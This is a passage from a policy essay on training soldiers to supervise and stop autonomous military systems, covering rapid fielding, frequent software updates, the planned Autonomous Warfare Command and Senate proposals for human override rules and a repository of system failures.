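Commanders want autonomous systems now. At Fort Bragg, Colonel Tom Monaghan, who directs an Army innovation unit, told reporters that a system that is completely ready tomorrow is no good to soldiers who are leaving today. The Army has told its new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command to prioritize fielding several kinds of autonomous equipment, including weapons and breaching machines, by fiscal 2028. On this schedule, the equipment will often reach soldiers before testers have found the flaws that instructors need to cover in training.

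Software updates can make lessons outdated. The drone specialists' instructors revise their material for every class, and the title of Tucker (2026), *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, describes the technicians' job similarly. If a manufacturer updates a drone every three weeks, a student on a 15-week course will see about five versions of it. A flaw from the second week may be gone by graduation, and the student may keep checking for it while missing a new one.

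One answer is to split the training in two. The course could teach habits that still apply after an update, such as checking a source that doesn't depend on the machine and confirming that a stop command worked. Each update would come with a short notice of known flaws and one or two practice runs at the unit. The Australian warning flag for recently changed models would suit this approach, since crews could see when their knowledge might be out of date.

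New fields also lack experienced people, because the machines are too new for anyone to have supervised them for long. Some of the drone specialists come straight from basic training, and one of the first ten robotics technicians is already teaching the next group. The shortage should ease with time if these soldiers stay in their jobs, but the Army repeatedly reassigned Patriot crews before they became proficient, and it could easily do the same here.

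Exercises that reward success make this worse, because a truck that clears a minefield counts as a success whether or not the soldier supervising it would have noticed a wrong turn. Officers at Fort Bragg praised the machines for speeding up attacks and keeping soldiers out of danger, which are good reasons to want them. But a planted fault may spoil the demonstration for the company that hopes to sell the truck and the officers who hope to use it, so neither has much reason to ask for one.

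Supporters of rapid adoption reasonably reply that soldiers learn a machine's faults by using it. Monaghan defended the Fort Bragg trials partly because they bring soldiers, manufacturers and buyers together. A soldier who has worked with a truck for months will know quirks that no test range revealed, and the manufacturer may fix them within weeks. Waiting also has drawbacks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine.

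This works well when errors are obvious, such as when a truck leaves its lane. But software that misses a buried mine appears to have worked until someone drives over it, and after a drone hits the wrong vehicle there may be nobody on the ground to report it. With errors like these, more use can make soldiers more confident without making them better informed. Hay recalls the M16 rifle, which the Army sent to Vietnam with little training and no cleaning kits. Soldiers learned from experience in firefights that it jammed.

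### A new command and the Senate's rules

On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also set a December 4 deadline for instructing the services on career fields in robotics.

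The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems rapidly while "winning the cost exchange," meaning that the systems should cost the enemy more to fight than they cost to make. The mission statement doesn't mention whether operators can stop these systems, but mission statements are short and the command could still take this on. It would be well placed to do so because each service now decides for itself what an operator must be able to do, and a single headquarters could require the same unannounced fault test of all of them.

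The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command whose duties would include joint training and doctrine, according to Arms Control Today. The proposal is part of a draft defense bill, finished on June 10, that also has the most detailed American rules so far on what an override needs. Autonomous weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. The committee still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

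These rules would give operators much of what training can't supply. But as Arms Control Today describes them, they apply to the equipment and don't require anyone to test the crew, so a force could comply even if its operators had never practiced using the abort button.

The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could help training more than any of its other provisions. Suppose 100 batteries each see a particular kind of false track about once every five years. A soldier on a two-year posting will probably never see one, but the repository would receive about 20 reports a year, which is plenty for an instructor to build a scenario from. Patriot crews in Kuwait in 2003 might have learned from such a repository about the false missiles that a battery in Jordan had already seen. Reports of near misses would also begin to show how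 often crews respond correctly, which accident investigations can't. The repository would depend on soldiers being willing to report their own mistakes, so the military would have to avoid punishing them for doing so.

The bill requires the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That independent office faulted the Army's Patriot training standard in 2011, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the proposed robotics command would get some testing authority of its own. However, a command under pressure to field drones quickly is a poor substitute for an independent tester.

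None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to move toward debating the bill, but the motion needed 60 votes, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no action after July 27. The separate bill that would fund the Pentagon was still a committee draft on November 15, so Congress hadn't settled the test office's budget either. Hegseth may not wait for Congress on the new command, since he can delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo.

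The repository probably has the best chance of surviving, because a House subcommittee has proposed its own program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Brown, writing for the law firm Wiley Rein. Congress often finishes its annual defense bill in December, so some of these proposals could pass within weeks. Even then, the services wouldn't have to certify that their operators could catch an error.
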